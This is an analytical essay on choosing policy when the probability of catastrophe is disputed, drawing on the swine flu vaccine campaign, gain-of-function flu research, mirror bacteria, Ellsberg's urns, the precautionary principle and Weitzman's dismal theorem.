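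President Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population, and a meeting of leading experts voted unanimously in favour. Few people disagreed openly. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed this. Some members reportedly rejected it during a break because they thought distributing the vaccine after an outbreak began would take too long. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, saw only minor symptoms in four of them, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely.

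The pandemic of 1968 had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination had prevented the entire cost of a similar pandemic, spending $135 million was worthwhile at any probability above about 3.5%:

$$\frac{135 \text{ million}}{3.9 \text{ billion}} \approx 3.5\%$$

If it had prevented only half the cost, the decision threshold would have been about 7%. The White House budget office asked how likely the flu was to return, but the experts had no good way to answer.

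Swine flu did not return that winter. About 40 million people received the vaccine before the government stopped the programme in December, because of reports that the vaccine caused Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then doctors had reported 107 cases and six deaths. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed and roughly doubled the programme's cost.

The side effect was serious but rare. Hansen and Tickner give a rate of one case per 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, and less than one per million among everyone else. For the 40 million people vaccinated, that is roughly 160 to 400 extra cases. If about 6% of them died, as in the early reports, the vaccine killed perhaps 10 to 20 people. Vaccinating those 40 million, a fifth of the population, could have saved at most about 6,600 lives in a pandemic like that of 1968. Counting only deaths, the campaign was therefore worthwhile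 if the chance of such a pandemic was above about 0.3%. An imperfect vaccine would raise that figure, but not by much.

Hansen and Tickner count the campaign as a false alarm but doubt it was the wrong decision. The suggestion to store the vaccine deserved more attention than it got. Manufacturers had to start in the spring to have any vaccine by winter, but injections did not begin until October. By then eight months had passed without another outbreak, which officials could have treated as a reason to wait.

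### Flu viruses that spread more easily

In 2011, research groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, but the virus hardly ever passed from person to person. Supporters forecast that the research would help them recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics forecast that an altered virus would eventually escape, or that someone would copy the methods.

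A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details, then changed its mind, and the journals published both studies in 2012. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for a year. The US government suspended funding for some experiments from 2014 to 2017 and then replaced the suspension with case-by-case review.

The two sides' estimates of the risk differed even more than the AI forecasts of 2023. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier put the yearly chance for his own laboratory below one in a billion, at least 100,000 times lower. Much of the difference came from the choice of reference class. Lipsitch and Inglesby started from accidents in high-security laboratories in general, while Fouchier argued that his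 laboratory belonged in a much safer class because of its equipment and its staff's training and vaccinations.

No known pandemic has come from these viruses, but that is weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate were correct, there would be about a 90% chance of no pandemic in 100 laboratory-years. The COVID-19 pandemic made the dispute more urgent but did not resolve it, because people still disagree about whether that virus came from a laboratory or from animals.

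In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for work that makes a biological agent more transmissible or changes which species it infects, if the result could seriously harm society. It replaces policies from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, according to *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* in Becker's Hospital Review. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for a campaign group, Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the policy and expects it to cover experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

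The policy moves the general dispute about forecasts to individual experiments. It covers experiments with a "substantial risk" of producing a more dangerous agent, so scientists must predict their results before applying for money. Those who fail to recognise and report dangerous work can lose their funding and be barred from more for up to five years. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, says in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that the policy could prove both too lax and too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks it will discourage infectious disease research in general. About half of the 40 projects the government has suspended since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Other specialists warn in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for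 the next outbreak.

### A warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A "mirror" bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism could evade human, animal and plant immune systems, and that the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not affect it. They recommended that nobody create one without convincing evidence that it would be safe.

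Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so the evidence is a 299-page technical report that reasons from known biology, such as how enzymes and immune receptors recognise molecules by their shape. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, the researchers thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away. Several had once hoped to create mirror organisms but changed their minds after doing the analysis. A conclusion that goes against a scientist's ambitions is somewhat stronger evidence than one that supports them, though it does not replace an experiment.

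Even if someone creates mirror bacteria, the danger is uncertain. The bacteria would find fewer usable nutrients. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that British scientific advisers thought the reversed structure that hides the bacteria from the immune system might also make it harder for them to infect ordinary cells.

Scientists disagree more about how much research to restrict. The 2024 group wanted work on mirror molecules to continue, because these molecules last longer in the body and could make good drugs. But BBC Science Focus reports that in March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built some of the basic parts, including enzymes. A part useful for making drugs may also be a step towards a living cell. *Mirror Life*, an online essay, describes a series of meetings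 in 2025 about where to set the limits on research.

The warning has had some effect. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, its authors believe that no researchers are now trying to make mirror bacteria, and the American policy of July 2026 lists mirror organisms among the work it will not fund. No government has passed a law against creating them. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, want countries to agree on prevention before anyone can make a mirror organism. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, this is because they expect few reliable warning signs and think containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They also reject Szilard's method, because the materials and skills are spread around the world and secrecy would make rivals suspicious.

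### How often are early warnings wrong?

Seven famous disputes cannot show how reliable warnings are in general. The European Environment Agency made the most ambitious attempt to learn from a larger set, in two reports. The first covered 14 cases, including asbestos, radiation and CFCs, and in each, credible warnings existed long before governments acted. The first clear warning about asbestos, for example, came in 1898. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the agency asked its authors to judge past decisions by what people knew at the time.

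But the European Environment Agency had chosen cases in which the warning proved right. It could have found 14 such cases even if a thousand other warnings had been mistaken, so they don't show how often warnings are correct. The editors also looked for cases in which governments took precautions that proved unnecessary, and asked industry for examples, but found none they considered suitable. The agency acknowledged the lack of examples of unnecessary precautions when it published a second report in 2013.

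For that report, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the supposed danger and later evidence gave "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the danger did not exist. The counts come from their list of cases.

| Hansen and Tickner's judgement | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
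| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| No government regulated it | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics looked at only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution created another risk | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three false alarms concerned the artificial sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. Critics had also listed damage to the ozone layer as a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner classed it as a real danger.

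The count does not show that precaution is "nearly always beneficial", although PreventionWeb cites it in support of that claim. Hansen and Tickner did not add up the costs and benefits of all 88 precautions. They also did not start from a list of everything governments had regulated, so 4 in 88 is not the rate at which regulators act on false alarms.

The definition has a large effect on the result. If later research cleared all 32 unsettled cases, and governments had regulated every one, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36. Regulators shouldn't be blamed for the 11 unregulated cases, but some of those were mistaken warnings, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. A count used to judge how far to trust a new warning should include them.

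A critique published by Cambridge Network objects that the confidence level was the authors' subjective judgement. It also accuses the agency of bias towards environmental causes, citing its links with campaigning organisations. The agency's sympathies are a reason to check the classifications, but they don't make any of them wrong. At least one looks doubtful, because Hansen and Tickner list the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food regulators generally consider it safe. They admit that other researchers might classify the cases differently, and they published their full list so that others could try.

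Hansen and Tickner's finding is still informative. Of the 32 cases they regarded as settled, the danger was real in 28. Critics had chosen these cases as examples of overreaction, so one might have expected many more clear false alarms. Even a generous correction for bias would leave many cases in which the danger was real.

The count is much less informative about technologies that might kill most of humanity, because nearly all the cases concern chemicals, foods and medicines whose harms develop slowly or affect limited numbers of people. Scientists could study those harms in animals and patients and eventually determine which warnings had been right. A warning about mirror life belongs to a different reference class, in which hardly any cases have been settled.

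### Judging a decision by its result

A good decision can look bad afterwards. Suppose a government faces 20 separate dangers, each with a 10% chance of being real, and preventing each one would do a hundredth of the harm that the danger itself would. The government should take all 20 precautions. On average, 18 of them will turn out to have been unnecessary, and critics will be able to call them false alarms. By the same reasoning, a government that never took an unnecessary precaution would almost certainly be ignoring some dangers that it should guard against.

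One unnecessary vaccination campaign is therefore little evidence about Ford's judgement. Testing the experts' forecasts would require many cases in which they gave similar probabilities, and in 1976 they did not write one down. People can still examine how the decision was made, including whether anyone seriously considered the alternatives. The vaccine committee considered them poorly, which would have been a failing even if the pandemic had come.

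Successful precautions create another problem, because they remove the evidence that they were needed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a technology would cause a disaster if nobody restrained it. Governments restrain it, and no disaster follows. If the restraint was certain to work, the quiet years were equally likely whether or not the technology was dangerous, so the forecast should stay at 50%. If the restraint had a 20% chance of failing, the forecast should fall only slightly:

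$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 44\%$$

The agency's editors considered whether the millennium bug, a fault that threatened to make computers misread the year 2000, was a false alarm. Few important systems failed, but programmers had spent years repairing them, so the small number of failures does not prove that the danger was imaginary.

A harmless result is better evidence of safety when people go ahead than when they hold back, but luck can produce it too. The decades without nuclear war, for example, fit both views equally well: York's, that Truman could safely have waited to develop the hydrogen bomb, and the opposing one, that mutual fear of hydrogen bombs kept the peace.

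People learned most when they could measure the cause of the feared harm separately from the harm itself. Scientists who flew aircraft into the ozone hole found the chlorine compound that the theory required, and they could use measurements like these to calculate how much ozone the Montreal Protocol would save. The experiments with mice let the NIH relax its rules for a reason other than the absence of an epidemic. Researchers can do similar work on mirror life by exposing immune cells to individual mirror molecules and seeing whether the cells respond, without making anything that can reproduce. In slides published by the National Academies, the 2024 working group recommended studying the risks in this way, without moving closer to creating a mirror bacterium.

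## How can one choose when the probabilities are in dispute?

People who cannot agree on the probability of a disaster may still agree on what to do about it. Suppose a government must let a new technology proceed, restrict it or ban it. The technology is either benign or dangerous, and nobody knows which. The table gives the value of each outcome to society in arbitrary units.

| Option | If benign | If dangerous |
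|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 |
| Restrict | 60 | −60 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

Restriction prevents 94% of the harm but gives up 40% of the benefit. A ban also prevents the remaining 6% of the harm, but it gives up all of the benefit.

### When a disagreement matters

If *p* is the probability that the technology is dangerous, the expected values are

$$\text{Proceed: } 100 - 1100p \qquad \text{Restrict: } 60 - 120p \qquad \text{Ban: } 0$$

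Proceeding and restricting are equally good when 40 = 980*p*, which makes *p* about 4.1%. Restricting and banning are equally good at 50%. Proceeding is therefore best below about 4.1%, restricting between 4.1% and 50%, and banning above 50%.

| Forecast of danger | Proceed | Restrict | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.9 | 59.9 | 0 |
| 10% | −10 | 48 | 0 |
| 20% | −120 | 36 | 0 |

A disagreement about probability affects the choice only if a decision threshold lies between the forecasts. If the threshold is between 3% and 5%, a person who forecasts 0.1% should want to proceed, and one who forecasts 20% should want to restrict. People who forecast 10% and 20% should both want to restrict, so they have no practical reason to settle their difference. People who forecast 3% and 5% do have a reason, even though their forecasts are much closer together.

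Proceeding by mistake also loses more than restricting by mistake. Restricting loses 39 units of expected value if the 0.1% forecast is right, while proceeding loses 156 if the 20% forecast is right. A sceptic who gives the 20% forecast more than about a one-in-five chance of being right should therefore accept the restriction.

The thresholds depend on the payoffs, which people may also dispute. Suppose the safeguards work less well than the government hopes, and the loss from restricting a dangerous technology is 500 instead of 60. Restriction is then the best option only if the probability of danger is between about 7% and 11%, and someone who forecasts 20% should want a ban. A dispute over whether safeguards work can therefore matter as much as one over how likely the danger is.

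A larger disaster would lead both forecasters to favor stricter policies, but they would still disagree. If both losses in the original table were 100 times as large, the thresholds would fall to about 0.04% and 1%. The person who forecasts 0.1% would then want to restrict, and the person who forecasts 20% would want a ban.

### Rules that need no probabilities

Some decision rules avoid the dispute by leaving probabilities out. Under the statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which for a potentially catastrophic technology means a ban.

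Leonard Savage, also a statistician, proposed choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is the difference between its value and that of the best option in the same circumstances. If the technology is benign, the best option is worth 100, so a ban has a regret of 100 and restriction a regret of 40. If it is dangerous, the best option is worth 0, so restriction has a regret of 60.

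| Option | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Restrict | −60 | 60 |
| Ban | 0 | 100 |

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested scoring each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes, with more weight on the best outcome the more optimistic the person is. If that weight is *α*, proceeding scores 1100*α* − 1000 and restricting scores 120*α* − 60. Banning is best if the weight is below 50%, restricting is best from there up to about 96%, and proceeding is best above that.

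These figures correspond to the thresholds for expected value. No option in this table does better if the technology is dangerous than if it is safe, so an optimism weight of 96% has the same effect as a 4% forecast of danger. People who use Hurwicz's rule to avoid naming a probability still have to choose a weight that works like one, and they may find the weight harder to defend than a forecast because it isn't meant to reflect evidence.

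Maximin has the opposite fault, because it would require a ban even if the chance of danger were one in a trillion. The decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg made a related objection in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). People who rely only on maximin ignore whatever they do know about the probabilities, and Ellsberg thought that complete ignorance was rare or nonexistent. Maximin is also very sensitive to which outcomes are listed. If a ban had a remote chance of causing a loss of 61, because the technology might have prevented another disaster, the rule would favour restriction instead.

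The trouble with deciding by regret is that adding an option the government would reject can change its choice between the others. Suppose it could also fund a crash defence programme that yields 50 if the technology is dangerous and −30 if it is benign. The best result with a dangerous technology is now 50, which raises restriction's largest regret to 110, while the ban's stays at 100. The programme's own largest regret is 130. The government would therefore reject the programme, but its availability alone would make the government switch from restricting the technology to banning it. Ellsberg noted that people who decide by regret cannot rank their options consistently.

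### Ellsberg's urns

Savage is better known for defending probabilities. He proved that people whose choices obey certain axioms act as if they gave every event a probability and maximised expected value, where value is how much they want each outcome. Under one of these axioms, the sure-thing principle, a case in which two bets pay the same amount should not affect the choice between them.

Ellsberg described choices in which many people break this principle. In his simplest example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people don't care which colour they bet on in either urn. But they would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and the same goes for black. If their choices revealed probabilities, red and black would each have a probability below 50% in the unknown urn, but the two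 must add up to 100% because every ball is red or black.

The next example tests the sure-thing principle directly. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People most often choose A over B and D over C. C is A with an extra $100 for yellow, and D is B with the same addition. Choosing A over B implies that red is more probable than black, but choosing D over C implies the reverse, so no set of probabilities fits both choices.

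Maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret cannot explain these choices either, since under each rule people would be indifferent between A and B and between C and D. Ellsberg thought people choose this way because they care about how good their information is as well as what it suggests. They know there are 30 red balls, but there could be any number of black balls from 0 to 60. He called this poor quality of information "ambiguity" and expected it to be high where evidence is scarce or unreliable or where informed people disagree widely.

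Most of Ellsberg's evidence came from asking people informally what they would choose, although he cited a similar experiment by John Chipman that had similar results. Several prominent economists obeyed the axioms, but others broke them and, after thinking it over, wanted to keep their choices. According to Ellsberg, Savage was among those who broke them and stood by their choices when last asked.

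Such choices may still be unwise. Suppose a cautious person picks D over C, then learns that the ball is not yellow. D is now a bet on black and C is a bet on red, so the same caution that made the person prefer A to B makes them want to swap D for C. Had the ball been yellow, either bet would have paid $100. They can therefore predict that they won't prefer D once they learn whether the ball is yellow, yet they choose it. A government that plans a policy this way may want to abandon it after the first piece of news, even if the news is no surprise.

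### Using a range of probabilities

Between a single forecast and no forecast at all, people can use a range. Under the rule proposed by Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, they work out each option's expected value for every probability in the range and compare the lowest results:

$$V(\text{option}) = \min_{p \,\in\, \text{range}} \; E_p[\text{value}]$$

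For probabilities from 0.1% to 20%, the lowest expected value is −120 for proceeding, 36 for restricting and 0 for banning. The government should therefore restrict, since that option has the highest minimum. The rule also fits Ellsberg's choices. The probability of black could be zero, so the lowest expected value of B is $0, while the expected value of A is $33 whatever the probability of black.

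Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their rule from axioms weaker than Savage's. Under one of them, uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally attractive options is at least as good as either. With Ellsberg's unknown urn, for example, tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

In the government's case, only the highest probability counts, so it makes no difference whether the sceptics say 0.1% or 4%. But if another forecaster said 60%, restriction's lowest expected value would fall to −12 and the government would have to ban the technology. Anyone who wanted a ban would therefore have a reason to exaggerate, and the parties would probably argue about who was qualified to forecast.

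Ellsberg had already suggested a milder rule, which combines an option's expected value on the best estimate with its lowest expected value in the range:

$$\rho \times \text{best-estimate value} + (1-\rho) \times \text{lowest value}$$

The weight *ρ* expresses how much the person trusts the estimate. Suppose a government's best estimate of the danger is 2%, within the same range of 0.1% to 20%. It would proceed on the estimate alone, but under Ellsberg's rule it would proceed only if *ρ* were above about 0.88.

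A defender of Savage would object that the 2% already includes the bad possibilities, so this rule counts them twice. Ellsberg imagined the cautious person replying that they would trust the estimate when betting pennies, but not when the stakes were important. He also pointed out that his rule favours whatever people already do, because familiar risks seem better understood than new ones. That confidence may be mistaken, and the rule may keep a society doing something dangerous. For example, a country used to relying on nuclear weapons might reject disarmament because the effects of disarming are harder to predict.

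*Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with a stricter standard from the economist Truman Bewley, under which one option is better than another only if its expected value is at least as high at every probability in the range. By this standard, restricting is better than banning, because its expected value is higher at every probability from 0.1% to 20%. The standard does not rank proceeding against restricting, because each is better for part of the range. The two sides can therefore rule out a ban together without agreeing on the probability, but they would need another rule, or a compromise, to choose between proceeding and restricting.

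### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known guide to acting under scientific uncertainty in international law and politics. Governments adopted one version at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, agreeing that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment.

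This version rules out one excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't determine how much evidence of a threat should justify action or how much a society should spend. Stronger versions require anyone who wants to introduce a technology to show first that it is safe. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria took this position.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction, because there are usually risks on all sides. In the dispute over bird flu research, for example, one side fears an escaped virus and the other fears being unprepared for a natural one. Neither fear is proven, so each side can invoke the principle against the other. Sunstein argues that the principle seems to be a clear guide only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

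The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tries to repair the precautionary principle by limiting when it applies. He treats it as a form of maximin that is reasonable only under conditions adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls. It applies when people lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes if they chose another option. Gardiner adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic, which excludes merely imagined threats.

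These conditions would prevent maximin from justifying a ban on a technology over a one-in-a-trillion fear. But people in a real dispute may disagree about whether the conditions hold. In the government's case, a ban is justified only if people care little about a benefit of 60 or 100 and cannot accept a loss of 60. Someone whose child might be cured by the technology would reject the first claim, and many people would reject the second.

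Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, keeps the principle broader but requires consistency. If some level of evidence for a catastrophe is enough to justify a precaution, the same level of evidence must not show that the precaution could cause a catastrophe too. People should choose the least costly precaution that passes this test. If a loss of 60 would be bad but not catastrophic, restriction and a ban both pass, so people should choose restriction because it is cheaper.

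Steel's test resolves Sunstein's objection when the risks on the two sides are unequal. For mirror bacteria, the feared harm of creating them is global, while not creating them would mainly mean losing some possible uses, especially if work on mirror molecules continued. For flu research, if the evidence for each fear is about equally good, the test may rule out both a complete ban and unrestricted work. Scientists would then have to look for safer ways to get the same knowledge.

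### The dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman derived a kind of precautionary principle from ordinary expected-value reasoning. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argued that when people cannot put an upper limit on how bad a disaster might be, the least likely outcomes can outweigh everything else in the calculation. He called this result the "dismal theorem".

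Weitzman starts from the familiar idea that money is worth more to poor people than to rich people. In a common model, the value of a little extra consumption is

$$\text{value of an extra unit} = C^{-\eta}$$

where *C* is a person's consumption as a share of today's level and *η* measures how much they dislike risk. Weitzman suggests that *η* is about 2. If consumption fell to a tenth of today's level, an extra unit would then be worth 100 times as much as it is now.

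Next, suppose that the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Very large falls are then so improbable that they hardly affect the average, provided people know how wide the curve is. In practice they have to estimate its width from a limited number of observations, perhaps none of them from a catastrophe. When they average over all the widths that might be correct, they get a distribution with a "fat" tail, in which probability declines much more slowly as the size of the fall increases.

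The expected value today of one extra unit of future consumption multiplies the value at each level by its probability:

$$E[M] = \beta \int e^{-\eta y} f(y)\,dy$$

Here *y* is the logarithm of future consumption, *f*(*y*) is its probability density and *β* is a discount for the delay. As *y* falls, the value rises exponentially, while in a fat-tailed distribution the probability shrinks only as a power of *y*. The table shows the result for a thin tail, *e* to the power −*x*²/2, and a fat one, *x*⁻¹⁰, where *x* = −*y*. The table omits constant factors, so only the trend down each column matters.

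| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra unit | Value × thin tail | Value × fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/150 | 22,000 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| 1/22,000 | 490 million | 10⁻¹³ | 0.05 |
| 1/490 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 23,000 |

If the probability distribution has a thin tail, people can safely ignore the worst outcomes. If it has a fat tail, worse outcomes eventually add more to the expected harm even as they become less probable, and the expected harm is infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but with any finite amount of data, the exponential growth in harm still eventually outpaces the fall in probability.

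Nobody could survive on a 490-millionth of what people consume today. Weitzman accepted that infinity was not a sensible answer and set a minimum level of consumption, below which everyone is dead. He linked this minimum to *λ*, a measure of how much consumption people would give up to reduce the risk of death. *λ* is about 100 times a year's consumption for an individual and presumably much larger for civilisation as a whole, though nobody knows how much larger. His theorem is that the expected value grows without limit as *λ* does.

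The effect is large even for ordinary numbers. With *λ* at 1,000 and *η* at 2, the value of consuming *C* is 1,001 − 1/*C*, and death has a value of zero. People now have a value of 1,000, which a 0.5% chance of extinction reduces to 995. If they could pay a share *w* of their consumption to remove that chance, the most they should pay is given by

$$1001 - \frac{1}{1-w} = 995$$

so *w* is about 83%. If *λ* is 100, the same calculation gives 33%. With *λ* back at 1,000, even the 0.12% forecast of the sceptics in the 2023 exercise would justify giving up about 55% of all consumption. So when stakes are this high, people may argue at length about a probability while the answer depends just as much on a value that nobody has measured.

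Weitzman's example was the warming that would follow a doubling of greenhouse gases. Using 22 studies available in 2007 and a rough allowance for methane escaping from thawing ground, he estimated a 5% chance that the temperature would eventually rise by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these estimates "unbelievably crude", but thought that was a reason for more concern, because poorly known probabilities make the tail fat. On this view, people need no special rule to explain why ambiguity should worry them, at least when the possible harm is open-ended.

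### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he argued that the tail has to be very fat or people have to be extremely averse to risk.

He showed this with a simpler model in which the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to *Cᵏ*. Multiplying by the value of an extra unit gives *C* to the power *k* − *η*, and the total is infinite only if

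$$\eta \geq k + 1$$

He estimated *k* from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimates ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5, depending on the sample. If *k* is 3, *η* would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists usually find.

This is a useful check, but the record is a poor guide to a global catastrophe because it consists of disasters that struck countries while much of the world could still trade with them or send aid. Nordhaus also acknowledged that the fat tail applies to consumption in his model but to the logarithm of consumption in Weitzman's. This difference matters because under Weitzman's assumption the total is infinite for any positive *η*.

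Nordhaus also criticised the temperature estimates. Weitzman had averaged the extreme results of separate studies. But if the studies use at least partly independent evidence, combining them should leave less uncertainty than the average study has. Nordhaus also used Antarctic ice cores to derive an upper limit of about 12°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, which would cut off the tail of the temperature distribution. Weitzman defended the averaging in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), saying the studies were better seen as rival models than as repeated measurements of one quantity. He added that even a firm limit on temperature would leave the damage at high temperatures almost unknown.

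Nordhaus pointed out that the dismal theorem does not include policies, and a policy matters only if it changes the outcome. If no available measure could stop the very largest asteroids, the possibility of such an impact should not affect spending on measures against smaller asteroids, however terrible the impact would be. He suggested testing how far a decision depends on the tail of the probability distribution. Suppose planners consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, and forbid building within 100 metres of a fault. As they include rarer earthquakes, the best distance might settle at some figure or keep growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres. The dismal theorem describes their problem only if the distance never settles.

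Weitzman recognised that his theorem, taken too literally, could "freeze all progress", and he wanted people to judge each danger by how much they knew about it. He thought the theorem might also apply to other risks, including pandemics, biotechnology and "runaway computer systems", but he considered climate change more worrying.

### When tiny probabilities take over

Nordhaus's most general objection was to the value Weitzman placed on avoiding zero consumption. If that value is infinite, a society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid whether its chance of hitting the Earth is one in 10 billion or one in 10 to the power of a million. Weitzman replied that Nordhaus used the same kind of value function in his own climate models, so if it produces absurd results for extreme losses, those models are also in doubt.

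Philosophers call a way of choosing "fanatical" if a large enough prize or loss can always outweigh its improbability. Nick Bostrom illustrates the problem with a story in which an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but whatever probability he gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet worthwhile. If a government chose this way, anyone who could describe a terrible enough disaster could control public spending.

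One remedy is to limit how bad any outcome can be rated. Weitzman's minimum level of consumption does this, but the answer then depends heavily on where the limit is set. A limit also means that once a disaster is bad enough, making it ten times worse hardly matters, which many people find hard to accept when the difference is billions of lives.

Another remedy is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, such as one in a million. Weitzman thought such cutoffs arbitrary, since they replace a small, uncertain number with exactly zero. Their effect also depends on how people divide up the dangers. If a thousand separate hazards each have a chance just below one in a million, the chance that at least one occurs could be almost 0.1%, but a government that applied the cutoff to each one would ignore them all.

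A better response is to apply the same scrutiny to every option. If there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that a technology will destroy the world, there may be a similar chance that it will prevent something else from doing so. Weitzman himself asked how the fat tail of climate change compares with those of proposed remedies, such as nuclear power or deliberately altering the climate. If nobody has reason to think the remote possibilities on one side are more probable or more serious than those on the other, they should roughly cancel out, and the choice can be based on the more ordinary consequences.

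This response doesn't justify ignoring every small probability. A physical mechanism, an accident record or a sound theory can be a reason to take one danger more seriously than its imaginary opposites. The main disputes about AI and engineered viruses also involve much larger probabilities than Pascal's. Even the AI sceptics' 0.12% is about 1 in 800. People routinely pay for protection against risks of that size, so anyone who dismisses such a forecast as too small needs to show that the precaution would cost more than it is worth.

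## Can a policy be built to change as evidence arrives?

Governments rarely have to settle a technology's whole future at once. They can take a first step, look for evidence and decide the rest later. This helps only if the evidence arrives in time and someone acts on it. AI companies that promised to stop at certain levels of danger have had trouble with both.

### What waiting is worth

In the earlier payoff table, proceeding is worth 100 if the technology is benign and −1,000 if it is dangerous, restricting is worth 60 or −60, and a ban is worth 0 either way. Suppose a government puts the chance of danger at 20% and can wait for a test that always gives the right answer. It would proceed if the technology proved benign and ban it otherwise, for an expected value of

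$$0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 0 = 80$$

Without the test, the government's best choice is to restrict the technology, which has an expected value of 36. It should therefore wait for the test if the delay reduces the expected value by less than 44. For someone who forecasts 0.1%, the test raises the expected value only from 98.9 to 99.9, so waiting is worthwhile only if the reduction is less than 1.

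The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained this advantage of waiting in 1974. Arrow and Fisher considered land that someone could develop now or later. Development destroys the land for good, so preserving it has extra value because it keeps both choices open. Economists call this option value. A comparison of average costs and benefits misses it, and it exists even for people who don't mind risk. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. A government would have much less reason to wait if it could withdraw a released technology before the technology did any harm.

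People with different forecasts can value a test almost equally. Without the test, someone who forecasts a 4% risk would narrowly prefer to proceed, and someone who forecasts a 20% risk would restrict the technology. But to get the test result, the first should accept a loss of up to 40 from delay and the second a loss of up to 44, so they could agree to wait.

Most of this value disappears if the test is unreliable. Suppose it catches only half of dangerous technologies and never raises a false alarm. Starting from 20%, there is a 10% chance of an alarm, which would lead to a ban. Otherwise the technology passes, and the chance of danger falls to about 11%. That is still above the 4.1% threshold for restriction, so the government would restrict the technology anyway. The expected value is

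$$0.1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 46.7 \approx 42$$

The test is now worth 6 instead of 44. If the technology's effects would be spread evenly over ten years, and each year of delay removed one year of them, a perfect test would justify waiting up to five and a half years, and this test up to about 17 months.

Evidence also has to arrive while it is still relevant. Anthropic (2026), which develops the AI model Claude, supported a long laboratory trial to learn more about biological risks from AI. It found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

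### Looking for the futures in which a policy fails

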